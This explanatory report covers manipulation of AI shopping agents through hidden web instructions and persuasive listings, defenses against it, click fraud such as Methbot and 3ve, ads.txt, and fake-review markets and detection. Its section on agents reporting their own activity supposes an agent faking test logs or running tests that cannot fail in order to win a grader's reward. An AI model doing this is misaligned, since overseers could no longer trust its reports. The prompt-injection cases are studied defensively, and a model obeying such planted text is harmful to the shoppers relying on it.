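Both studies used 2025 models, and their results may not hold for later versions. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from preferring the bottom row of the page to preferring the top row when Google replaced a preview with the official release. SafeGEO tested newer models, but it used a different task and did not include the successors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4.1.

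### Instructions hidden on the public web

Experiments show what hidden instructions could do, but not how often people use them. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. A program scanned for typical phrases, Google's Gemini model classified each match by whether it seemed out of place, and people reviewed the results.

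Most of the initial matches were false alarms, such as security articles explaining prompt injection. The real instructions were mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners. Some were harmless or even useful, such as requests to add context to a summary. Others were meant to make AI assistants promote a business over its competitors, and at least one appeared to come from an automated marketing tool.

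Google also found a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, but did not publish the underlying counts. The figure covers attempts to steal data or destroy files, not attempts to win rankings. The security company Forcepoint released a similar report the same week that also found both harmless and malicious instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

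The scan left out most social media and could miss instructions with unusual wording. It also did not measure false or slanted product claims, which contain no telltale phrases. A seller who can get the same result with an ordinary-looking buyer's guide has little reason to risk hiding commands in a page.

### Defenses and their cost to honest sellers

Several existing filters fail because the new attacks are well written. A perplexity filter looks for improbable strings of words, so it could detect earlier attacks made of garbled text, but it caught only 3% to 5% of the attacks in Yu and colleagues' tests. In GEO-BENCH, the fluent edits that worked best were on average more predictable than the original descriptions. A safety classifier caught almost nothing because it looks for harmful content, and praise for a product such as a car hose is not harmful.

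Flagging long texts caught more than 80% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of honest texts, because the attacks were several times longer than normal descriptions. Attackers can evade this check by writing less, but shortened attacks reached the top three less than 20% of the time, compared with 51% for the full versions.

SCI-Defense uses a language model to score each text for persuasive techniques, such as disparaging competitors or leading the reader step by step to a verdict. It moves texts with high scores to the bottom of the ranking. It caught 90% of the reasoning attacks and 96% of the fake reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. On informational web pages, where the arguments were subtler, it caught only 50% and 77%, respectively.

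If 1 listing in 1,000 were manipulated, only about 7% of SCI-Defense's flags would be correct. The researchers acknowledge that a large shop would see many false flags. They record a reason with every flag so that sellers can appeal.

The alternative is to paraphrase every listing or cut it to a fixed length before the model reads it. In a smaller test with 105 successful attacks, paraphrasing stopped 98, while cutting and SCI-Defense each stopped 104. But paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest products out of the top three and cutting pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

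This advantage disappears when manipulation does not look like an argument. SCI-Defense caught less than 1% of texts that claimed a product suited every possible use, and 2% to 3% of those that adopted a confident tone or added made-up statistics. Of 51 successful manipulative rewrites of various kinds, SCI-Defense stopped 10 and paraphrasing stopped 35. But paraphrasing also removed 30 of 44 products that had reached the top three after legitimate improvements to their style, while SCI-Defense removed none of them.

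Nimase and colleagues tested a different language model as a detector, with a threshold that flagged 6% of honest descriptions. It caught about three-quarters of the edits that added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of those that made the text sound more authoritative. Thresholds also transferred badly between shops. One that flagged 5% of honest descriptions in four collections of listings flagged 43% in a fifth.

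Wen and colleagues tried changing the recommending model's instructions. Telling it to disregard commands in its sources changed the rate at which flawed products reached the top three by at most three percentage points, since most of the misleading sources contained no commands. Asking it to justify its choices with citations made Qwen do worse, perhaps because a misleading page is easy to cite. The best method was to have the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products. This reduced the top-three rate for flawed products to 50% for Gemma, 39% for Qwen and 73% for Devstral, still far above the rates with truthful sources.

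That method helps for much the same reason TrustRank does. A seller can write anything on its own page but has less control over what others write. The method helps less when the seller is the only source.

### One answer instead of ten links

Someone who sees ten links can notice that a glowing review comes from the company that makes the product. Lily Ray, a search consultant quoted by Ticong, worries about a move toward "one true answer", which leaves users with less reason to do their own research. AI search tools often link to their sources, but Germain says people seldom click the links.

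In SafeGEO's tests, Gemma's top three included one of the best products in 71% of cases with truthful sources and 68% with misleading ones. A shopper who looked at all three would usually have had a good option either way. But misleading sources raised the share of first choices that broke one of the shopper's requirements from 17% to 76%, so an agent that bought the first choice would usually have bought an unsuitable product.

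The profit condition also changes when an agent gives a single answer. The fifth link on a page still gets some visitors, but a product the agent does not choose gets no sale, so more of the gain, G, goes to whoever comes first.

The agents in Microsoft's simulated market did not make up for this by reading far more pages than a person would, though in principle an AI agent could. Most contacted only a few businesses, however many were available, and longer lists led to worse purchases. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers, measured as the value of suitable orders minus the prices paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

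Shoppers who all use the same model are also likely to make the same mistake. In Allouah and colleagues' tests with eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. A text that works on a popular model could reach a great many customers at no extra cost, though the seller may have to write a new one when the model changes.

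## How click fraud creates paid activity without customers

Sellers who cannot rely on ranking well can pay for ads instead. Under *pay-per-click* advertising, a business pays each time someone clicks its ad. If the ad appears on another company's website, that company, called the *publisher*, gets a share of the fee. A program counts the clicks, and payments are based on that count.

A publisher can earn money by clicking the ads on its own site or by writing a program that does so. Many advertisers set a daily budget, so a rival business can use it up with false clicks. The ad then disappears for the rest of the day, and the rival has one fewer competitor. In *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates*, Immorlica, Jain and colleagues (2005) put the price of a click at around a dollar, so a simple script that clicked a million times could cost an advertiser $1 million.

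A click is weak evidence of interest even when nobody is cheating, because people tap ads by accident and automated programs open them while collecting pages. Bad clicks are also hard to tell from good ones, because some come from real people using real browsers. By 2004, the Indian press was reporting on people who were paid to click ads. The Media Rating Council, a US body that sets standards for counting audiences, avoids the word "fraud" because it implies an intent that an auditor often cannot establish. The industry instead uses the term *invalid traffic* for ad views and clicks that advertisers should not pay for, whatever caused them.

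### Methbot and 3ve

Advertisers also pay for views, particularly of video ads, and two large frauds that ended in a US court relied on faked views. Publishers sell most of this ad space through automated auctions. When someone opens a page, a program sends out a *bid request*, a message that names the site and describes the visitor. Advertisers' programs return bids within milliseconds, and the winner's ad appears. Several companies may resell the space before the advertiser buys it, so the advertiser often has to trust that the site's name is correct.

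Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian national, ran an ad fraud scheme known as Methbot from September 2014 to December 2016. Other ad networks paid his network to place ads on websites. According to *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2018), he and his partners instead rented more than 1,900 servers in commercial data centers and used them to load the ads on fabricated pages under the names of more than 5,000 websites. The servers ran fake browsers that imitated a person moving a mouse, scrolling and stopping videos midway, and that appeared to be signed in to Facebook. The group also leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and falsely registered them as home connections. Businesses paid more than $7 million for ads that no person saw.

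The same office gave higher counts in *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* (2021), listing more than 2,000 servers, 6,000 publishers and 765,000 addresses, but still put the loss at more than $7 million. Industry estimates were far larger. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) repeats a figure of $5 million a day, which would have passed the prosecutors' total in a day and a half. Prosecutors probably counted only the losses they expected to prove, but estimates based on traffic can be much too high because many bid requests never lead to a sale.

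The second fraud, 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), consisted of three operations, and the indictment covers one of them. From December 2015 to October 2018, Sergey Ovsyannikov, Yevgeniy Timchenko and Aleksandr Isaev used more than 1.7 million malware-infected computers. Hidden browsers on these machines opened fabricated pages and loaded ads without the owners noticing. Methbot had forged registrations to make its servers look like home computers, but these machines really were in homes and businesses. The group's control servers also checked whether security companies had flagged a machine for fraud. This is typical of an *adaptive attacker*, who changes method after learning what a defense catches.

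Businesses paid more than $29 million for these ads, or about $17 per infected computer over nearly three years. Such small earnings are worthwhile only if someone else pays for the computers and electricity.

Google and the security company White Ops identified 3ve in 2017 and referred it to law enforcement. It produced more than three billion bid requests a day at its peak, according to Google's *Industry collaboration leads to takedown of the “3ve” ad fraud operation* (2018). Malaysian authorities arrested Ovsyannikov in October 2018, and the FBI and its partners then began dismantling the network. They redirected traffic from 23 domains connected with the scheme or its malware and searched 89 servers. Google reports that 3ve's bid requests fell close to zero within 18 hours.

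The takedown worked quickly because 1.7 million computers depended on a small number of control points. Google's figure covers only 3ve's own traffic shortly after the takedown, so it does not measure whether ad fraud declined overall.

A jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021. That November, the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million, though prosecutors said he had pocketed at least $4.8 million. He lost his appeal in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Russian National Behind 'Methbot' Loses Bid to Undo Conviction* (2023). Ovsyannikov and Timchenko pleaded guilty in 2019 and were later sentenced. In 2022, when Isaev was still at large, Switzerland handed over $15.1 million of the proceeds, about half of what businesses had paid, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*. The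 defendants police could reach lost heavily, but five of the eight were at large when the indictment became public.

### A price that makes extra clicks worthless

Immorlica and colleagues looked for a way to charge for clicks that would leave a fraudster with nothing to gain from adding more. They started from a common type of auction. A program estimates each ad's *click-through rate*, the share of views that lead to a click, and multiplies it by the advertiser's bid per click. The result is what the advertiser is in effect offering per view, and the highest offer wins. When someone clicks, the winner pays:

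r / (the winner's estimated click-through rate)

Here r is the runner-up's offer per view. If r is 1 cent and one view in 100 leads to a click, the price is $1 per click.

A false click costs the advertiser money immediately, but it also raises the estimated click-through rate, which makes later clicks cheaper. Immorlica and colleagues proved that the two effects cancel out if the program estimates the rate from the number of views between clicks. In the simplest version, the price of a click is:

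r × (the number of views since the previous click)

Suppose an ad gets 1,000 views at 1 cent per view. If viewers click 10 times, there are 100 views per click, so each click costs about $1 and the bill is about $10. If a fraudster raises the total to 500 clicks, there are two views per click, so each click costs about 2 cents and the bill is still about $10.

The proof divides the price of each click among the views since the previous click, at 1 cent per view. The count restarts after each click, so no view adds more than 1 cent to the bill, whatever the pattern of clicks. The bill is about $10 rather than exactly $10 because the price of the first click also covers views from before the 1,000 began. With one honest click per 100 views, those earlier views add at most $1 on average, which becomes a smaller share of the bill as the number of views grows.

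A program can also get a steadier estimate by averaging over several past clicks. This spreads each view's 1 cent over several later clicks without changing the total. The result holds even against an attacker who knows in advance which views will lead to honest clicks.

Other sensible estimates lack this property. Suppose the program estimates the click rate as the share of the last 1,000 views that led to a click. An attacker can add false views throughout, click on all of them for 1,000 views, click on none for the next 1,000, and repeat. At the start of each burst, the estimated rate is still low after the quiet period, so the price per click is high just when clicks become frequent. By the researchers' formula, if the honest rate is 1% and the attacker produces one view in ten, the advertiser pays about 47% more per view. They report that a similar attack works when the program averages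 over a fixed period of time.

The theorem covers a single ad slot. It assumes that the same advertiser keeps winning that slot and that the runner-up's offer per view does not change. Real auctions often have several slots, and false activity could change who wins. For example, a rival could repeatedly load an advertiser's ad without clicking, which would lower the ad's estimated click-through rate and perhaps its rank. Immorlica and colleagues did not test their method on real traffic.

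Even when all the assumptions hold, advertisers still pay for false views. At 1 cent each, running up a $1 million bill takes 100 million false views instead of a million false clicks. Someone with a simple script couldn't produce that many, but Methbot and 3ve each produced billions. The method also leaves the false clicks in the advertiser's statistics. An advertiser who sees 500 clicks per 1,000 views might conclude that the ad is a great success and raise the bid.

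### Payment per sale and refunds

An advertiser can avoid paying for fake clicks and views by paying only when a customer buys something, as Amazon has long done with websites that send it customers. A fake visitor who never buys then earns the publisher nothing. However, the advertiser knows how many sales it made and now has a reason to report fewer.

The same pricing method could remove that incentive. Suppose 1,000 views lead to two sales and the advertiser owes 1 cent per view, which comes to $10, or $5 per sale. If the advertiser hides one sale, the program calculates a rate of one sale per 1,000 views and charges $10 for the sale that was reported. Under the same assumptions as before, the advertiser still owes $10.

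Payment per sale also invites false claims about who caused the sale. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2024) lists manipulation of credit for sales as one of the three general forms of ad fraud. A publisher might claim a commission on a customer who was going to buy anyway. Payment per sale also suits ads meant to make a brand familiar poorly, since a purchase may come months later in a shop. Still, a sale is much better evidence of a real customer than a click, because the buyer has to pay.

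Refunds correct the bill afterwards without changing how advertisers are charged. Google's *Invalid clicks* defines invalid clicks as those without genuine interest in the business, including accidental clicks, automated ones and those meant to raise an advertiser's costs. Google removes the ones it detects from the bill and credits advertisers for some that it finds later. Since November 2026, it has also shown advertisers its own estimate of what this saves them, according to *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Osmundson, 2026), though Google earns money from clicks.

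A refund helps the advertiser, but it deters a dishonest publisher only if the publisher also loses its share of the click revenue. It does even less to deter a rival who clicks on the ad to stop it from showing. If false clicks exhaust the budget by noon, the advertiser still loses the customers it would have gained that afternoon, even if it gets a credit on the next invoice.

### What ads.txt stopped

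Methbot and 3ve could sell space on a well-known site because buyers had no way to check who was allowed to sell it. In May 2017, an industry association, the IAB Tech Lab, introduced *ads.txt* to give buyers a way to check. A publisher puts a public text file on its website that lists every company authorized to sell its ad space, along with the publisher's account number at each company. A buyer offered space on a newspaper's site can look up the newspaper's file and should refuse the offer if the seller is not listed.

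From January 2018 to April 2019, Bashir and colleagues checked the 100,000 most popular websites, and later a longer list, for the file. By the end, 62% of the popular sites that sold ads by automated auction had one. The researchers also recorded which companies handled each ad. In April 2018, 46% of the publishers with a file made every observed sale through authorized sellers, and a year later 77% did.

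The files were full of mistakes. They named 2,381 different sellers, but more than half of those names were not working internet domains. Buyers also kept accepting ad space they could not check. Only 59% of the publishers whose space passed through Google's exchange had a file. Bashir and colleagues point out that they measured compliance and could not measure the effect on fraud.

The best evidence about fraud comes from 3ve. White Ops and Google estimated that ads.txt could have prevented 80% of 3ve's bid requests in early 2018, according to AdExchanger's *How Ads.txt Took Down 3ve, As The FBI Took Down Its Creators*. The headline overstates the effect, since 3ve kept running until the arrests and the estimate assumes that buyers would have refused every unauthorized offer. Google also had a stake in the result, because one of its product managers had worked on the standard. But 3ve's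 operators did move from famous sites to smaller ones without an ads.txt file, and AdExchanger reports some evidence that the fraud moved to mobile apps, which ads.txt did not yet cover.

Dishonest publishers also learned to misuse the files. A company that owns several websites may legitimately sell all their ad space through one account. In *dark pooling*, unrelated sites share an account, so a buyer cannot tell a respected site's space from that of a site it would never pay. Some middlemen create such pools by selling many clients' space under one account number. A disreputable site can also copy entries from a respected site's ads.txt file into its own. Payments for space sold under those entries may go to the respected site, but the entries help the disreputable one look acceptable to other ad networks.

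*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) counted nearly 80,000 cases of pooling, not all of them dark, and found that pooling was widespread among well-known misinformation sites. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), a study of more than seven million websites, concluded that these standards are regularly misused because nobody verifies whether companies apply them properly.

Verification seems to help. Vekaria and colleagues sent warnings about dark pools to about 1,700 publishers, 644 ad networks and 635 advertisers over nine months. Warnings to ad networks were the most effective, and 82% of the networks that received one fixed pools in their own systems. Most had presumably not looked for the problem before, and they had little reason to, since they earn a share of every sale.

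ads.txt therefore made it harder to sell space in a famous site's name, which was the basis of both Methbot and 3ve. It cannot show whether a visitor is a person. An authorized seller can still send a publisher's ads to a million infected computers.

### When an AI agent clicks for a real buyer

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy a desk lamp for less than $60. The agent clicks a shop's ad, compares the lamp with two others and buys it. It is unclear whether the click is invalid under Google's definition, because it is automated but also reflects genuine interest in the shop's product. In rare cases, a click already leads to a sale before Google classifies it as invalid. Google then removes the click from the advertiser's statistics but leaves the sale in.

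Companies that check ad traffic have mostly treated agents as invalid. In late 2025, Digiday's *When bots look like buyers* reported that two of the largest, Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify, counted them as general invalid traffic, the category for routine visits by programs such as crawlers. According to *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026), a third company, HUMAN Security, puts agents that identify themselves in the general category and counts those that hide what they are as "sophisticated" invalid traffic. In July 2026, the Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* listed agent activity with a human involved among its unsettled "grey areas". The council expects to complete new standards in phases by early 2027.

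Publishers can lose advertising revenue before anyone has settled whether their traffic is invalid. After Integral Ad Science reported invalid traffic on the news site Salon in 2025, one advertiser stopped all its spending there. Justin Wohl of Salon blamed a spike in visits by agents and complained that the site still had plenty of human readers. An executive at the advertising company Raptive told Digiday that it had not found enough of this traffic to worry about.

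HUMAN, which sells bot detection, reported that AI agents made 2.6 times as many requests to its customers' sites in October 2026 as in September. Product and search pages received 85% of the requests and checkout pages 1.9% (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). Microsoft's analytics service, Clarity, recorded a checkout in 25% of agent sessions, compared with 15% of human ones (Rijo, 2026, *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*). The 1.9% and 25% figures can both be accurate because a session can include dozens of requests and only one checkout. Clarity's figure doesn't show whether the agent or its user pressed the checkout button.

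Figures for ad clicks are harder to interpret. DoubleVerify's technology chief, Tal, writes in *What the “Bot Fingers” Era Means for Advertising* that AI bots accounted for up to 15% of clicks on ads without protection. Lunio reports that invalid traffic on one type of automated Google search campaign rose from 2.46% to 5.28% between October 2025 and June 2026, according to a sponsored Search Engine Journal page, *AI Max Is Sending Retailers 72% More Invalid Traffic* (2026). Both companies sell protection against such traffic. Before treating all these clicks as waste, an advertiser would need to know how many were made by or for real buyers.

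Detection tools may not be able to tell whether there is a customer behind a visit. Resemble AI tested its own detector and six widely used competitors on AI agents that hid their automation. The company says the competitors caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of the agents and its own detector caught at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, notes that the company published neither the number of visits nor how often its detector mistakes people for agents. If one visitor in 100 were an agent and the detector wrongly flagged 2% of people, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Even a perfect detector would show only that a visitor was an agent, not whether it was shopping for anyone.

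A genuine shopping agent can also inflate an advertiser's bill. In a DoubleVerify laboratory test described in *AI Is Clicking Your Ads (And Wasting Your Budget)*, an episode of the podcast Retail Media Breakfast Club, an agent trying to buy an out-of-stock shampoo kept clicking, 10 or 20 times. If each click were on an ad and cost $1, the advertiser would pay $20 for 20 clicks from one interested customer. Under Immorlica and colleagues' pricing, with one new view per click, the same 20 clicks would add about 20 cents to the bill.

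A sensible rule would depend on what the advertiser is paying for. A video ad meant to make people remember a brand is wasted on an agent, so the advertiser should not pay for the view. A shop selling lamps has no reason to refuse to pay for a click that brought it a buyer, and paying per sale handles that case without identifying the visitor. Clicks that lead to no purchase are harder to judge. People also compare products and leave, but an agent might open fifty shops' ads for a single purchase, and each of those clicks would be worth much less than a person's.

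### Agents that report their own activity

AI agents also report work that nobody else has observed. A coding agent may report that it ran 100 tests, and a research agent may list 100 sources it says it read. If a grader model gives higher scores for longer lists, each entry is like a click that a publisher reports from its own site.

A detailed report is poor evidence that the work took place. Zhukov's servers faked mouse movements and video pauses because ad buyers' programs checked for them, and a language model can just as easily write a convincing log of tests it never ran. An overseer should get the record from the system that ran the tests or delivered the pages, and the agent should not be able to edit it. Verifying which agent submitted the report also helps, but, as with ads.txt, it does not show that the reported event happened.

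An accurate record can still describe useless work. An agent might really run 100 tests that could never fail, much as people hired to click on ads really do click. The reward could be set so that it does not rise with the number of tests, as the pricing theorem suggests. As with payment per sale, it could also depend on a result that someone else can confirm, such as whether the repaired program passes tests the agent has never had access to.

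Reading is harder to confirm, because a server's log can show that an agent opened a document but not that it used what it read. An overseer can instead check whether the sources support the statements attached to them, and a small sample is often enough to reveal a widespread problem. If 20 of 100 cited sources do not support the agent's statements, someone who checks five at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one. Checking ten raises the chance to about 90%.

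## How fake reviews are bought and found

Like advertisers who pay per sale, online shops use purchases as evidence that a customer is real. Amazon marks a review as a "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer bought the product on its site. But a seller can privately refund the buyer, in which case the label shows only that someone placed an order.

### The refund market

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studies a market that runs on such refunds. Sellers on Amazon recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone can find by searching for "Amazon Review". Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants joined these groups and picked out about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews. On an average day in 2020, about 23 groups were active. Each had about 16,000 members and received 568 requests a day, though many people and products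 appeared in several groups.

A seller posts a photo of a product, such as a cordless vacuum cleaner, and an interested member replies by private message. The member then searches Amazon for certain keywords, finds the vacuum cleaner in the results and pays full price. The seller does not send a link, because Amazon might detect it. Sellers usually ask the member to wait ten days before posting a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller then refunds the purchase through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers accepted only US customers who had reviewed other things.

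The main cost to the seller is therefore the product. Suppose a seller charges $25 for something that costs $15 to make, and Amazon takes 8% of each sale. The seller refunds the $25 and about $1.64 in sales tax, covers a PayPal fee of 73 cents, and receives $23 from Amazon. The seller loses $4.37 on these payments and also gives away the $15 product, so the review costs about $19.37. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller breaks even if the review brings in about 2.4 extra sales.

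If m is the seller's margin, meaning the share of the price left after production costs, the number of extra sales needed is:

(1.175 − m) / (m − 0.08)

A better-made product that also sells for $25 but costs $20 to make would need 8.1 extra sales to break even. So at a given price, fake reviews are a better investment for the seller whose product costs less to make. The calculation leaves out punishment and assumes the reviewer gets no commission.

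It may also explain why He and colleagues saw sellers buying only positive reviews. To post a verified complaint about a competitor's $25 product, a seller would have to pay the competitor $25 and get none of it back. The benefit would also be smaller, because customers who avoid that product might buy from a third seller.

### What the reviews bought

When their sellers first appeared in the groups, the products had slightly higher ratings than their competitors, averaging 4.4 stars compared with 4.2, although earlier campaigns may have raised their average. Only 94 of the 1,500 products were in their first month on Amazon, and the median product already had 45 reviews.

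After recruiting began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of reviews per week roughly doubled. The rise in ratings began to fade after about two weeks. Estimated sales rose from around 16 to 20 units a week, partly because the reviewers' own purchases count as sales. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and stayed there for months.

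Sellers often cut prices and bought more ads at the same time, so these changes could have had other causes. The researchers were helped in isolating the effect of reviews by a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers of 74 products began recruiting reviewers just before or during the purge and got little or no increase in reviews. Their products' sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the rank of products that recruited at other times improved by about 16%. The 74 products were older and already had more reviews, so the researchers compared them with similar products from the larger group. They also repeated the analysis with two false purge dates and found no such difference. This is good evidence that the reviews themselves increased sales, although 74 products is a small comparison group.

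Ratings and sales after fake review campaigns suggest that the reviews do harm buyers. Some economists had argued that they might do little harm, because if sellers of good products bought most of them, the reviews would work like advertising and help new products get noticed. But *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio) reports that the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks of a seller's last request for fake reviews, and that sales fell too. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Some angry buyers may have been trying to correct an inflated average instead of reporting how bad the product was, but they too had expected something better.

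### Amazon's slow deletions

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products in the sample, compared with 23% for competing products. It seems to have chosen fairly well, since the deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars and the remaining ones 4.24. The "verified purchase" label would not have helped it choose, because 98% of the deleted reviews had the label, as did 96% of the others.

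The deletions came too late to stop sellers from profiting. Half of the deleted reviews had been up for more than 53 days, and the average was over 100 days, while the median recruiting campaign that the researchers observed lasted six days. Amazon did not seem to lower the products' search positions when it deleted their reviews, so sellers kept part of the gain. A deletion two months later barely reduces G in the profit condition, and L stays close to zero if nothing else happens to the seller. Amazon also has mixed incentives because it earns a commission on the extra sales.

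### Hotel reviews with and without a booking

Before the refund market became well known, *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) tested whether requiring a purchase reduces fake reviews. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia required reviewers to have booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. The researchers collected reviews of 2,931 US hotels that appeared on both sites in October 2011.

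Mayzlin and her colleagues tested whether the gap between a hotel's ratings on TripAdvisor and Expedia was different for hotels with more reason to cheat. They couldn't simply compare the two sites, because TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher in general, giving hotels an average of 3.52 stars against 3.95 on Expedia. The small owner of an independent hotel keeps most of the benefit of a fake review and has little else to lose, while a company with 40 hotels risks the reputations of all of them to help one. When TripAdvisor caught an executive of an Irish hotel soliciting positive reviews, it also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

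The results fit this reasoning. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimated that a hotel next door to an independent with a small owner had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 reviews, including 37 with five stars and about 30 negative ones.

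The study did not identify any individual fake reviews, so these estimates depend on the assumption that no other difference between the sites explains the pattern. This assumption is more plausible for the negative reviews. Travelers on TripAdvisor might like small independent hotels more than Expedia's customers do, but it is hard to see why they would dislike a hotel for being next door to one.

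The drawback of requiring a booking was fewer reviews. The average hotel had 42 reviews on Expedia, about a third as many as on TripAdvisor. A site with few honest reviews is also easier to distort, because each fake one that gets through counts for more.

Costly evidence works only if the person who supplies it bears the cost. A hotel guest who pays for a room and then praises it has given up money that a liar would rather keep. The Amazon reviewer has given up nothing after the refund, and Amazon cannot see the refund because it goes through PayPal. The review still costs the seller about $19 in the example, which rules out buying thousands of reviews for a product that few people want. The purchase requirement therefore still limits fake praise, and probably limits attacks on competitors even more, but a purchase no longer shows that the reviewer wanted the product.

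### Detecting fakes by their wording

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) seemed to show that a program could recognize fake reviews from their text, without knowing who paid for which reviews. They paid 400 online workers one dollar each to write a fake positive review of one of 20 Chicago hotels, and matched these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews that they took to be truthful. A program trained on word patterns and psychological cues sorted fake from real with nearly 90% accuracy.

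Three students who judged 160 of the reviews as real or fake were right only 53% to 62% of the time, and chance could explain two of their scores. All three were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake when half of them were.

Two years later, in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (2013), Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues tried the same approach on Yelp, which filters out suspicious reviews but keeps them visible on a separate list. They first repeated the earlier experiment on the original data and got 88.8%, but their best result on positive Yelp reviews of popular Chicago hotels was 67.6%.

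The paid workers used noticeably different words from real guests, probably because they were describing hotels they had never visited. The filtered Yelp reviews were worded much more like other reviews. A hotel's own manager, for example, can describe the lobby well. The original program had learned to recognize people who were writing for a study and had no reason to worry about a filter.

Even 68% overstates how useful the program would be, because the researchers tested it on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews. Yelp had filtered about 14% of the reviews in their full collection. At that rate, going by the program's error figures for restaurants, fewer than a quarter of the reviews it flagged would be ones Yelp had filtered.

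When Mukherjee and colleagues used signs of abnormal reviewer behavior instead of wording, accuracy rose to 86%. But nobody knew which Yelp reviews were really fake, so the researchers treated Yelp's decisions as the correct answers. If Yelp's secret filter relies on behavior, as they suspected, a program that also uses behavior will naturally match its decisions. The experiment therefore shows more about how the filter works than about how many fakes it catches.

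### Detecting buyers by their shared reviewers

The Facebook groups provided a list of products whose sellers had been seen trying to buy reviews. Earlier researchers had no such list. In *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) used the list to look for sellers who bought fake reviews, rather than for the individual reviews. They combined the roughly 1,500 products on the list with 2,714 competitors and drew a network in which two products are connected if the same person has reviewed both.

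Products with honest reviews get them from millions of shoppers, while sellers in the refund market share a much smaller pool of willing reviewers. Suppose two products each have 100 reviewers. If the reviewers were picked at random from 6 million shoppers, the products would share 0.0017 reviewers on average. If they came from one Facebook group of 16,000 members, the average would be about 0.6, or 375 times as many. Real shoppers do not choose products at random. New parents, for example, review many of the same baby products, so the actual difference is smaller, but it is still large enough to be useful for finding fake reviews.

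For each product, the researchers calculated several measures of its place in the network. One was PageRank, the formula that link farms were built to exploit. Another was the *clustering coefficient*, which is based on how many pairs of the products connected to a given product are also connected to each other. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the products and used it to predict which of the remaining 20% had bought reviews. Network measures gave better predictions than wording, images and details such as ratings and timing, on every measure of accuracy. Adding all the other information to the network measures improved the predictions only slightly.

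Sellers were known to have bought reviews for about a third of the products in this test, which is probably a far higher share than in an ordinary shop. A larger trial, closer to normal conditions, covered 65,000 home and kitchen products with 11 million reviews, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The method flagged about 1,500 products whose sellers had likely bought reviews. The researchers then checked these with their trained model, which indicated that many were probably flagged correctly. This is weaker evidence than finding the sellers in a Facebook group, because the model also relies heavily on the network.

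*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) supports the approach with independent evidence. Its method used only public data and recovered 92.2% of reviewers who were known to have been recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products that had separately appeared in Facebook groups, and the sellers behind the other 13 may have recruited elsewhere. In Amazon reviews from 2023, the method placed about one in eight verified five-star reviews inside a structure that looked like coordinated recruitment. Some of those reviews could be honest, since real customers buy these products too.

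A reviewer can change a suspicious phrase in seconds, but to escape the network method, a seller would have to find reviewers who don't work for other sellers. People who will write only one fake review in exchange for a free product are hard to recruit. Brett Hollenbeck, one of the researchers, makes the same point in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* He advises shoppers to ignore five-star reviews and read the most recent ones, because disappointed buyers tend to post after the fake reviews appear.

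### Reviews written by AI

Language models have made the wording of a review even less informative. For *Creating and Detecting Fake Reviews of Online Products*, Salminen and colleagues (2022) generated fakes with GPT-2, an early language model. A program trained on examples of its output detected them almost perfectly, while people did much worse. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) used newer models for *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"*, and people correctly told real reviews from generated ones only 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. Language models did no better on the same reviews.

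These results are compatible because the successful detector was trained on text from the same model that wrote the fakes, much as the hotel program was trained on reviews by the paid workers. A shop does not know which model a fraudster uses or what instructions the fraudster gives it. It also cannot assume that AI text is fraudulent, because a real customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest complaint.

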